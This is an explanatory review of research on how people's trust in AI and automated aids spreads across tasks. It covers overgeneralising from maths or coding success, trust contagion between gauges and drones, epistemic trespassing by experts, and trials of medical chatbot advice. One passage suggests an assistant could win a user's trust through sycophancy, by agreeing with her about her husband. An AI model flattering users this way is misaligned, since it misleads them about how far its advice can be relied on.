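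The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. With this margin of error, mistakes on easy tasks could still have lowered bids for the AI by up to about 3 cents, as much as two extra mistakes did. Mistakes on easy tasks also made participants' survey answers more negative than mistakes on hard tasks did, for example about whether AI makes them more productive. Anthis and colleagues varied the difficulty only of the AI's failures, where Dreyfuss and Raux had found the weaker effect, and did not test whether success at a difficult task makes people rely on an AI more.

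### Better models and wider use

A better AI can serve people worse if its successes encourage them to use it for tasks it does badly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan give the example of two AIs that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who understands the first AI's limits asks it only for arithmetic and never gets a wrong answer. If she sees the second AI do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it about all three subjects equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

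The researchers looked for this problem in eight real language models. They used their trained program to estimate how strongly people would believe that a model could answer a question, after seeing its response to another. Each estimate then earned a score of

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $b$ is the belief, from 0 to 1, and $y$ is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. People therefore score well by believing in right answers and doubting wrong ones, and a large $\alpha$ makes it more important to doubt the wrong ones. For a user who would rely on the model only when at least 99% sure, $\alpha$ is 99. The researchers rescaled the average so that a perfect score is 1.

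| Model | Score if a user needs to be 50% sure | Score if a user needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first when the two kinds of error mattered equally and last when mistakes were very harmful. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. However, in the last column GPT-4 scores only about one point below Alpaca, a much weaker model. At that threshold, the score is roughly the average doubt that people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, which is 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The rescaling also means that making fewer mistakes adds almost nothing to GPT-4's score. A cautious user could well get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4, but she would be no better at predicting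 which answers would be wrong.

One of their examples resembles the difference between giving a checkable answer and giving advice. Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered an exam question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality is based on. People who saw a model answer that question correctly became more confident that it could tell in which of two stories someone does something clearly wrong. Llama-2 chose incorrectly between the two stories, one about a person stabbing a man in the heart and the other about a parent taking away a son's games for skipping school. Llama-2 is old, and a current model is very unlikely to make that mistake, but people could still take knowledge of moral philosophy for good judgement.

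Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people would learn from experience to use an AI only where it is better. Their 117 participants each made 60 choices between giving a maths question to a person and giving it to an AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. The AI got 66% right both on questions marked blue and on those marked green, while people got 78% of the blue questions right and 23% of the green, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green questions.

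For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. After the 60 rounds, 34% of this group chose the AI for both colours, and 55% found the best policy. The others saw the same AI presented as a plain "black box". Only 15% of them chose it for both colours, and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But it is discouraging that a third of the first group still overused the AI after so much feedback, even though the two kinds of question had different colours. Users of a real assistant get no such labels, and they seldom get feedback on personal advice.

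### Advice that is visibly off the point

Of all these teams' experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux's third came closest to personal advice. The participants were parents and expectant parents, and the chatbot was Dewey, which answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey's answers are mostly useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which parents had asked the same thing in different words and received useless answers. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding as more reasonable than the other. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat would be a reasonable misunderstanding, but one about the best brand of baby food would not.

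About 450 people saw the reasonable mistakes and about 450 others saw the unreasonable ones. Trust fell 75% more in the second group. At the end, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles. Only 3.3% of the first group (roughly 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly 6) went on to use Dewey, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

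These parents didn't need to know anything about car seats to see that an answer about baby food was off topic. Nobody told them how good Dewey's other advice was, so they judged it by a fault that anyone could see. A reply to the programmer that sounds sensible and stays on the subject of her husband would not show that fault, even if the advice were bad. The researchers varied only the kind of mistake, so they did not measure the effect of success in mathematics.

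### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI's success in maths or coding and then measured how far they follow its advice on health, relationships or policy. Biswas and colleagues leave both coding and tasks with unverifiable answers to future research. For now, any claim about how much such success raises trust in that advice is extrapolated from experiments on trivia, grammar and school mathematics.

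The experiment would not be hard to run:

1. Recruit people and give them realistic decisions about tax, a medical symptom, a relationship and a local policy. Ask what they would do before they see any advice.
2. Divide them at random into groups. One group hears nothing about the AI's record, one sees it do very well at maths and coding, one sees it do poorly, and one sees it do very well at something else, such as translation.
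3. Give every group the same advice in the same words. Within each group, half the participants get sound advice and half get a version with a serious fault that experts have written in.
4. Measure how far people move towards the advice, whether they check it, and whether they would give up part of their payment to ask a professional instead.
5. Repeat the experiment with a human adviser who has the same record in mathematics.

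The translation group would show whether mathematics has a special effect or any impressive skill has the same effect. The human adviser would show whether people generalise more from an AI's record than from a person's, as Kelly's results suggest. The faulty advice matters most for users, because if the maths record makes people follow sound and faulty advice equally often, it has made them more trusting but no better at telling the two apart.

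Participants must be unable to check the advice, but researchers could still know the right answer for some topics. They could use medical cases in which a later test confirmed the diagnosis, and policies that governments have already tested in trials the participants haven't heard of. For relationship advice, researchers would have to rely on counsellors' opinions, so they could measure how much participants' reliance changed, but it would be harder to tell whether participants had come to rely on the AI too much.

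The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose the maths record raises trust by 5 points out of 100, about the size of the carry-over in Biswas's data, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 50 people in each group, they would probably miss an effect of this size.

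## How trust and distrust spread across several automated aids

Pilots and plant operators often use several automated aids at once, and since the 1990s psychologists have studied whether a fault in one aid changes how people treat the others. Their experiments involve gauges, drones and household lights rather than maths or marriage advice. But the researchers know exactly how reliable each aid is, so they can see whether one aid's record affects people's trust in another.

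A person with component-specific trust has a separate level of trust for each aid. A person with system-wide trust treats all the aids as one unit. Most people are probably somewhere in between, and a simple formula illustrates the range:

$$\text{perceived reliability} = (1-w)\,r + w\,\bar{r}$$

Here $r$ is the aid's own reliability and $\bar{r}$ is the average reliability of all the aids. Trust is purely component-specific when $w$ is 0 and purely system-wide when $w$ is 1.

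### One faulty aid among two, four or eight

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people follow a moving target in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an aid that gave advice. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Participants formed one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid on its own record, so they trusted a perfect aid less when the other aid was unreliable.

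With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half the system, so Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also dropped the flying task. Participants still lost trust in the perfect aids. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' performance, but they still largely trusted the aids as a single system rather than individually.

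Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, tested people on eight gauges with automated aids. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were always right. People depended less on the seven perfect aids whether the faulty one raised false alarms or missed real faults, but false alarms reduced their dependence more.

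These researchers were mainly worried about people neglecting good aids. But anyone who really used one average for the whole system would also overrate the poor aid, especially if most of the others were good:

| Aids | Average reliability | Perfect aid underrated by | Poor aid overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 100%, one at 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Three at 100%, one at 70% | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
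| Seven at 100%, one at 70% | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

An assistant that is excellent at many checkable tasks and poor at marriage advice would resemble the last row. But people probably don't weigh successes and failures equally. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of 75 people who used a single aid in a memory test, found that the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Giving failures extra weight would lower the average, so the poor aid would gain less than the table suggests and the perfect aids would lose more.

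### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Distrust can also spread to equipment that people have never seen working. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Participants then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video. The version they read accounted for 37% of the variation in their average trust across the five devices. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, and in one version its low-fuel light came on with the tank nearly full. There, the version accounted for 33% of the variation. These averages include the device that failed, but trust in the others fell too.

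In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India. Those who read about the failure also had less trust in the pilots, the flight attendants and even the airline's chief executive.

Some of this distrust is reasonable, because an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect its landing gear too, and the chief executive is partly responsible for both. But emotion also seems to matter. In Mehta and Rice's analysis, it accounted for part of the link between the failure and the lower ratings. Rice and colleagues measured personal characteristics including age, sex and education, but the only one that predicted how far distrust spread was how negatively people feel when automated devices fail.

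### Whether a good aid raises trust in a poor one

Most of these studies make one aid fail and test whether people trust the others less, so they can show that distrust spreads but provide little evidence about the effects of success. In the programmer's case, her assistant's good code might instead raise her trust in its advice about her husband. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, also tested whether success with one task or aid raises trust in another.

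Her 329 participants watched video from two vehicles searching an office building for terrorists, bombs and injured civilians. Each vehicle had an agent that recommended an answer, which participants could accept or ignore. For some participants, both agents were right 75% of the time. For others, both were right 95% of the time, and the rest had one of each. In an earlier experiment, people without an agent were right about 82% of the time, so the 75% agent was less accurate than the participants' own judgement.

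| Agent | Trust, out of 9 | Share of recommendations people agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, beside another poor one | 5.59 | 77% |
| Poor, beside a good one | 6.03 | 77% |
| Good, beside a poor one | 6.84 | 83% |
| Good, beside another good one | 7.07 | 85% |

A good partner raised trust in the poor agent by 0.44 points. If we put these ratings into the formula in place of reliabilities, $w$ is about 0.45, roughly halfway between component-specific and system-wide trust. But the evidence for the rise is weak. Ross used a one-sided test, which gave a 4% probability that chance alone would produce a rise this large. The more usual two-sided test would give about 9%. People also agreed with the poor agent no more often than before.

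The rise also depended on what participants believed the agents were. When they thought the agents were two students, trust in the poor one rose by 0.90 points. It rose by 0.44 when they thought the agents were two different kinds of robot, and by only 0.04 when they thought they were two robots of the same kind. Ross had expected trust to spread most between robots of the same kind. Each group had only 33 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

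Ross's experiment suggests that one aid's success slightly raises trust in other aids without changing what people do. But her participants could watch the video and judge for themselves. The programmer has much less evidence for judging advice about her husband, so the assistant's record with code might influence her more.

Users may not regain trust even in an aid that improves. The Dalhousie University blog post *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse* describes an aid that went from 50% to 100% reliable over 300 trials while users' trust kept falling. However, those users had seen the aid fail from the start, whereas the programmer has had months of working scripts.

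### One voice or four

Whether distrust spreads may depend on whether people think they are dealing with one machine or several. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) had 82 students set the lights in four rooms with a simulated phone app. The students could adjust the lights by hand or ask a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Every room worked perfectly for 12 trials, but over the next 48, the living-room lights went wrong 40% of the time.

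| Average trust, out of 100 | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: the other three rooms | 45–46 | 63–68 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: the other three rooms | 44–46 | 41–43 |

With four voices, the students lost trust only in the living room. With one voice, they lost trust in the living room but gained it in the three rooms that still worked. Lopez and colleagues call this system-wide trust, because a fault in one room changed people's opinion of the others, but the effect is the opposite of the contagion that Keller and Rice found. The one-voice group may have been correcting ratings that were far too low for lights that always worked, but the four-voice group saw equally good performance in those rooms and didn't raise its ratings.

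Another possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that the assistant announced its own failures. A single assistant that reports failing in the living room is more believable when it reports success in the kitchen. When each room has its own assistant, one assistant's report of failure is no evidence that the others report accurately. If this explanation is right, people could also trust a chatbot's personal advice more when it reports its coding mistakes.

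The effect on behaviour is less certain. With one voice, students' use of the assistant in the working rooms rose from about 35% of trials to about 51%, while with four voices it barely changed. This difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Making automated aids look different may not be enough to keep people's trust in each one separate. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which distrust spread among four drones even when they differed in colour, size and wing shape.

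### People and tasks that may resist the spread

In Lee and Moray's experiments in the 1990s, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. When one subsystem became faulty, they could lose trust in it without losing trust in the others. These experiments lasted several days, while most later ones took about an hour, so people may learn with practice to judge each aid separately.

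Expertise may also help keep distrust from spreading. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports on an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots supervised groups of four simulated drones. A faulty drone didn't significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. But with so few pilots, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

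For maths and marriage, the more important question is whether trust spreads between very different tasks. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, a master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, Atchley (2023) had people supervise three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When the automation for a task involving animals became less reliable, people lost trust only in that task. However, problems with the coding of another task compromised the findings, so the thesis is weak evidence that trust stays separate.

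### Confident mistakes in maths and trivia

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the result. The researchers simulated the AI and gave the questions fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers and had to rely on the stated confidence. This put them in a similar position to people who receive advice they can't check, except that participants soon learned whether they had been right.

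At first, high confidence from the AI was a good sign that its answer was right. Then it gave five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. Participants' bets fell by 1.4 cents and didn't recover. Over the last 20 questions they bet 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen no such mistakes.

In another version, the questions were labelled as maths or trivia, and all the confident mistakes were on one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so over half of the drop carried over. This is stronger evidence that errors caused the change than Biswas's correlation between beliefs about successive tasks.

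However, a smaller bet doesn't necessarily mean less trust in the AI. Participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so they may have bet less because they had lost confidence in their own ability to tell good answers from bad. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested only whether mistakes on one kind of question lowered bets on another, not whether impressive answers in maths would raise bets on trivia.

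### From one AI to another

Distrust can also spread between separate systems. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures of AI in government. Participants generalised more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. In a real failure of this kind, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud.

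Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, and attribute it to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. They argue that this belief is often wrong in government, where agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors. It may be more accurate for chatbots, since leading developers use similar methods and train on much of the same public text. These studies examine failures, so they don't show that one company's olympiad medal makes people trust another company's chatbot.

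### One chat window for everything

A chat window has few of the cues that helped people separate aids in these experiments. The programmer gets her payroll script and the advice about her husband from one assistant, with one name and one writing style. Nobody labels her questions by type, and a conversation about the household budget can turn into one about divorce. Given the evidence from Kelly and colleagues, she probably also expects an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated than a person's.

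Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that a single assistant may use different specialised models for different tasks, in which case a fault in one may be a poor guide to the others. A programmer who sees the assistant make a confident mistake in her script could then ignore its sound advice to see a doctor.

Success could mislead her in a way that the gauge experiments don't capture. Suppose she has asked for 50 scripts, of which 45 worked, and for ten pieces of personal advice whose quality she never learned. If she keeps one score for the assistant, it is 45 out of 50, or 90%. It would be 90% even if all ten pieces of advice were bad, whereas a faulty gauge aid lowers the average when people notice its mistakes.

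## Human experts who give advice outside their field

Long before chatbots, people had to decide how far to trust brilliant advisers on subjects outside their field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested these claims and concluded that the vitamin had no such effects. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers funded his promotion of vitamin C and made fortunes from the tablets.

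A great chemist knows vitamin C's structure and how it reacts with other substances. But finding out whether it cures colds requires comparing people who take it with similar people who don't. Most colds go away on their own, so someone who takes the tablets and recovers has learned almost nothing about whether they work. Pauling's prizes were therefore weak evidence that he was right about the tablets, even though they were good evidence that he was very clever.

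### How skill in one field can hide its absence in another

Ballantyne defines experts in a field as people with enough evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence, the skill, or both. A statistician who has never read the medical literature lacks the evidence to judge claims about vitamin C and cancer, and a lawyer who has read all of it but can't tell a good trial from a bad one lacks the skill. Ballantyne objects to their being confident about the answer, but not to their looking into the question.

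Experts can stray outside their field without noticing, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized" questions. One of his examples is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. When the programmer asks whether to leave her husband, a good answer may draw on family law, household finance and psychology, as well as knowledge of the two people.

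An expert can defend crossing into another field by arguing that the field has nothing useful to offer, as Ballantyne says of astrology, but he warns that outsiders are bad at recognising a worthless field. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that this defence convinces only people who already think the field is worthless. An expert can also claim that evidence from her own field settles the matter, but then she has to explain why the debate continues.

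Ballantyne expects one of the most common defences to be that the expert's skills carry over, so he looks at psychological research on this. In a 1941 experiment, boys fired BB guns at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target when the experimenters changed its depth. But skills often fail to carry over to less similar tasks. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure.

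People may also apply a skill to problems it can't solve. Researchers gave schoolchildren some ordinary maths problems and included this one: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? About three quarters of the children answered with a number. A boy who said 36 explained that it was easy because he only had to add.

The boy did the sum correctly, which may have kept him from noticing that the question had no answer. Ballantyne makes a similar point about trespassers, drawing on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend to be bad at recognising how little they know. Experts who are used to being right may therefore feel equally sure of themselves in a field where they are usually wrong. Ballantyne wants to see a track record in the new field, just as we would ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to play some.

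He thinks trespassers without that record should learn the other field, keep to narrower questions, or work with somebody who knows it. He compares this collaboration to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land.

### Replies to Ballantyne

Watson (2022) argues that experts are justified in crossing into other fields more often than Ballantyne allows. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, partly agree, because they think outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that an outsider must also know when to defer and to whom, which includes taking the specialists' opinions and debates very seriously. Pauling had an answer to the medical researchers, but on this view he also needed a good sense of how much weight their results deserved.

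*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The worry is fair, because members of a profession gain when everyone else has to keep out. Ballantyne partly answers it by defining a field by its questions, not by university departments or credentials. A profession that claims a question still has to show that its members have the evidence and skills to answer it. As we will see, it is far from certain that a profession can show this for questions about marriages.

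Ballantyne's examples also can't show how often experts are wrong outside their field. Pauling is famous partly because he was so wrong, and nobody counts the experts who strayed into another field and were right. The experiments on skills are better evidence, but most of them tested children or people solving puzzles, not Nobel laureates.

### Copying successful people

Experts who give advice outside their field do most harm when other people believe them. People might believe them because, as Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue in *The evolution of prestige*, natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. Learners also flatter and defer to the people they copy, to stay close enough to learn from them. Once a few people defer to someone, others can see whom to copy without measuring anyone's success for themselves.

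Henrich and Gil-White think people evolved to copy successful people quite generally, because it is hard to work out which habits and beliefs made someone successful. A successful person would then have influence on unrelated matters too. But they think this influence has limits, and say that someone who doesn't care about grass hockey may give a star player no special deference.

Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested how general the copying is. They put 397 people into online groups for a quiz of 100 questions on geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects. For each question, participants could choose one of two answers or copy another player. In the first round, those who wanted to copy saw the other players' scores on that topic. In the second round, they saw only how often others had copied each player before, and had to choose which of two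 such records to look at.

| Records on offer | Record people preferred | Estimated chance of choosing it | Share of questions on which people copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, or a different topic | Same topic | 95% | 18% |
| All topics together, or a different topic | All topics together | 92% | 14% |
| Same topic, or all topics together | Same topic | 94% | 20% |
| A different topic, or a random number | A different topic | 89% | 7% |

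Participants strongly preferred the most relevant record, which is better judgement than the Pauling story might suggest. They may even have given too much weight to whether the topic matched. A player's overall first-round score predicted their second-round geography score better than their first-round geography score did, probably because the overall score covered four times as many questions. Yet participants hardly ever chose to look at the record for all topics.

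The last row of the table is closest to the programmer's situation. She has a record of the assistant's code but none of its advice on marriages, so she can't choose the more relevant record. Participants in that position used the record from a different topic, but they copied much less often than the other groups. Giving it some weight was reasonable, because players' scores on different topics correlated at between 0.29 and 0.55. The task was also easy because the quiz labelled every topic and participants had already tried all four.

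Outside the laboratory, how much people are admired may have little to do with how much they know. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, studied volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and kayaking clubs. Members' prestige was related to whether they held a formal position, such as captain or secretary, but not to how well they did in a quiz that the group took together.

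### Political agreement and skill with shapes

People can also credit someone with a skill because they agree with that person about something else. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", and in between to say whether they agreed with various political statements. After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four supposed other people, who were really computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing.

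Participants saw each program classify 20 shapes and learned every time whether it was right. They then rated all four and did 120 more trials, in which they chose which of two programs to consult about a shape. With no preference, they would have chosen each program 25% of the time. The researchers ran the experiment twice:

| Program | Share of choices, first and second experiment | Rating for skill with shapes, out of 100 |
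|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, good at shapes | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 |
| Agrees on politics, guesses shapes | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 |
| Disagrees on politics, good at shapes | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 |
| Disagrees on politics, guesses shapes | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 |

In both experiments, participants thought the guessing program that shared their politics was better with shapes than the skilled program that didn't. They also consulted the guessing program more often, but in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance. The ratings are hard to defend as an inference from politics to skill, because participants had watched both programs classify shapes.

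The effect may be smaller in the general population. Participants made the choices only if they could say which programs were more similar to them, and 37% failed this test in the first experiment and 46% in the second. The remaining participants had therefore paid attention to political agreement, but had not necessarily noticed which programs were good with shapes.

Marks and colleagues also tested for the reverse effect, in which skill with shapes would make participants feel that a program was more similar to them. This would be more like the effect of a maths medal. There was no such effect overall, but among the programs that shared their politics, participants rated the skilled one about 4 points higher for similarity.

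Brand's participants were much better than Marks's at judging each topic separately, possibly because Brand's quiz displayed a separate count for each topic, while Marks's participants had to remember 20 results for each program. People may also feel more strongly about political agreement than about skill at art history. This suggests that an assistant could seem competent to the programmer just by agreeing with her about her husband. Sycophancy would then win her trust more directly than skill at maths.

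### When experience produces good judgement

The programmer might decide to ask an expert on marriages instead. Whether that person is really an expert depends on what their experience could have taught them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) identifies two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what is going on or what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those clues.

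Chess meets both conditions, because its rules never change and players get quick, clear results from thousands of games. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them spot a good move without calculating every possibility. Nurses in intensive care for newborns can also recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, although at first they may be unable to explain how.

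In a 15-year study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events far in the future. Kahneman and Klein think such events are too hard to predict because history depends on too many accidents. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Forecasters also get little feedback, since someone who predicts events ten years ahead sees only a few rounds of results in a career.

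People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicion but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An adviser who says a marriage can't be saved and recommends leaving could also make that prediction come true.

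Kahneman and Klein also describe a review by James Shanteau of professions in which experienced people judge well or badly. It lists mathematicians, physicists and chess masters among those who judge well, and clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and court judges among those who judge badly. Nurses, doctors and auditors are on both lists because they are good at some parts of their work and not others. A human professional may therefore be a less reliable standard for advice on marriages than for mathematics, so a chatbot could give marriage advice as good as a professional's that still isn't good enough to rely on.

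Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's judgement is good. People often don't know where their intuitions come from, and may answer an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, Kahneman and Klein describe Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. People guess that her average grade is about as impressive as her early reading, although the two aren't closely related. Someone who expects a gold medallist in mathematics to give equally impressive advice about marriage is making the same mistake.

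### Whether a chatbot can trespass

Unlike Pauling, a language model has read widely in nearly every field. It seldom lacks a field's published evidence, so many of Ballantyne's objections to human trespassers apply to it less strongly. But much of the evidence that matters for the programmer's decision is unpublished, because it is about her own marriage. Reading about counselling also doesn't guarantee the skill to judge a particular case, just as reading every medical paper wouldn't make the lawyer a doctor.

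Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern human intuition, but they fit AI training quite well. Automatic checks give a model plenty of quick, reliable feedback in mathematics and code, but its feedback on marriage advice is mostly people's opinions of the answers. The model can still learn from what counsellors have written, but if they received poor feedback on their own advice, it may also learn their mistakes.

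The comparison with human experts is weakest on credentials. Pauling was widely known to be a chemist, so a sceptical listener could at least ask what he knew about medicine. A chatbot has no degree or job title to show where its competence ends, and its writing style doesn't change when it goes past that point.

A chatbot is much easier to test than a person. Nobody could have asked Pauling to judge thousands of medical treatments before deciding whether to believe him about vitamin C. A developer can put thousands of medical questions to a model in a day, which provides the kind of track record that Ballantyne asks for. If such a test resembles the user's question, she has little need to guess how reliable the model is from its skill at maths. However, the result applies only to the version tested, and the method works only for questions that somebody can score. A ten-year political forecast,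 for example, could not be scored until after the model that made it had been replaced.

Levy and Varley's requirement may be easier to test than the advice itself. Researchers could write personal problems, some where counsellors agree that the person needs a doctor, a solicitor or a women's refuge and some where no referral is needed, and count how often the assistant gets it right. A good result wouldn't show that the rest of its advice was sound, but the programmer would know that the assistant was likely to send her to someone else when she needed it.

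## Medical advice from chatbots

Medicine is a useful test of AI advice because doctors can often establish later what was wrong with a patient. AI models also do very well in medical exams, so researchers can check whether models with high scores help people make good decisions. For that to happen, the person has to mention the details that matter, the model has to identify the problem and how urgent it is, and the person then has to understand the answer and act on it.

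In an opinion article on BMJ Future Health (2026), the doctor Helen Salisbury points out that ChatGPT has scored more than 95% on the US medical licensing exam. But in a recent trial, chatbots led real people to the right diagnosis only 35% of the time.

### The Oxford trial

That trial was *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers first gave scenarios about ten medical conditions directly to the AI models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, who had to identify the condition and say what to do about it, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. Some participants, chosen at random, consulted one of the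 models. The others could use any other method, and most used a search engine.

| Who judged the scenario | Right condition | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| A model on its own | 94.9% | Just over 56% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| People using other methods, mostly search engines | Over 40% | No worse than with a model |

A model can evidently recognise an illness and still misjudge how quickly someone needs help. On their own, the models almost always named the condition, so nearly all the failures in the first column arose in the conversation. But they recommended the wrong action in over 40% of cases even when given the whole scenario, and accuracy fell by about another 12 points in the conversation.

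One scenario described bleeding around the brain, which can kill. When a participant reported suddenly getting "the worst headache ever", GPT-4o correctly advised them to seek help immediately. Another participant described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI, suggests a reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). She says models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and are trained much less on the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

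The participants also contributed to the failures. They tended to give information a little at a time and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis, which is the opposite of automation bias. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* adds that the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations in one reply, so people found it hard to know what to do.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse than someone working from a script. But that affects both groups, so it doesn't explain why people with a chatbot identified fewer conditions than people with a search engine. The result weakens one of the better arguments for these tools. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) quotes Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who encourages patients to use AI because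 its advice is much better than nothing and "better than what you would get from your second cousin". That may be true, but most people with a chatbot also have a search engine, and in this trial people using a search engine did at least as well.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

A written test case leaves out much of a doctor's work, because whoever wrote it has already decided which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors read the referral letter, asked about the patient's history and wrote down a diagnosis. In 66 cases, this first diagnosis matched the one they finally accepted. So if a chatbot could take a good history, it might recover much of what the Oxford participants lost.

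Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms to an AI built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. The AI listed possible diagnoses, and the list counted as accurate if the right one was among the top five. Accuracy was 28% higher on average in the versions that asked questions. Accuracy did not differ reliably between asking a doctor's standard questions (78%) and letting the AI choose its own (72%).

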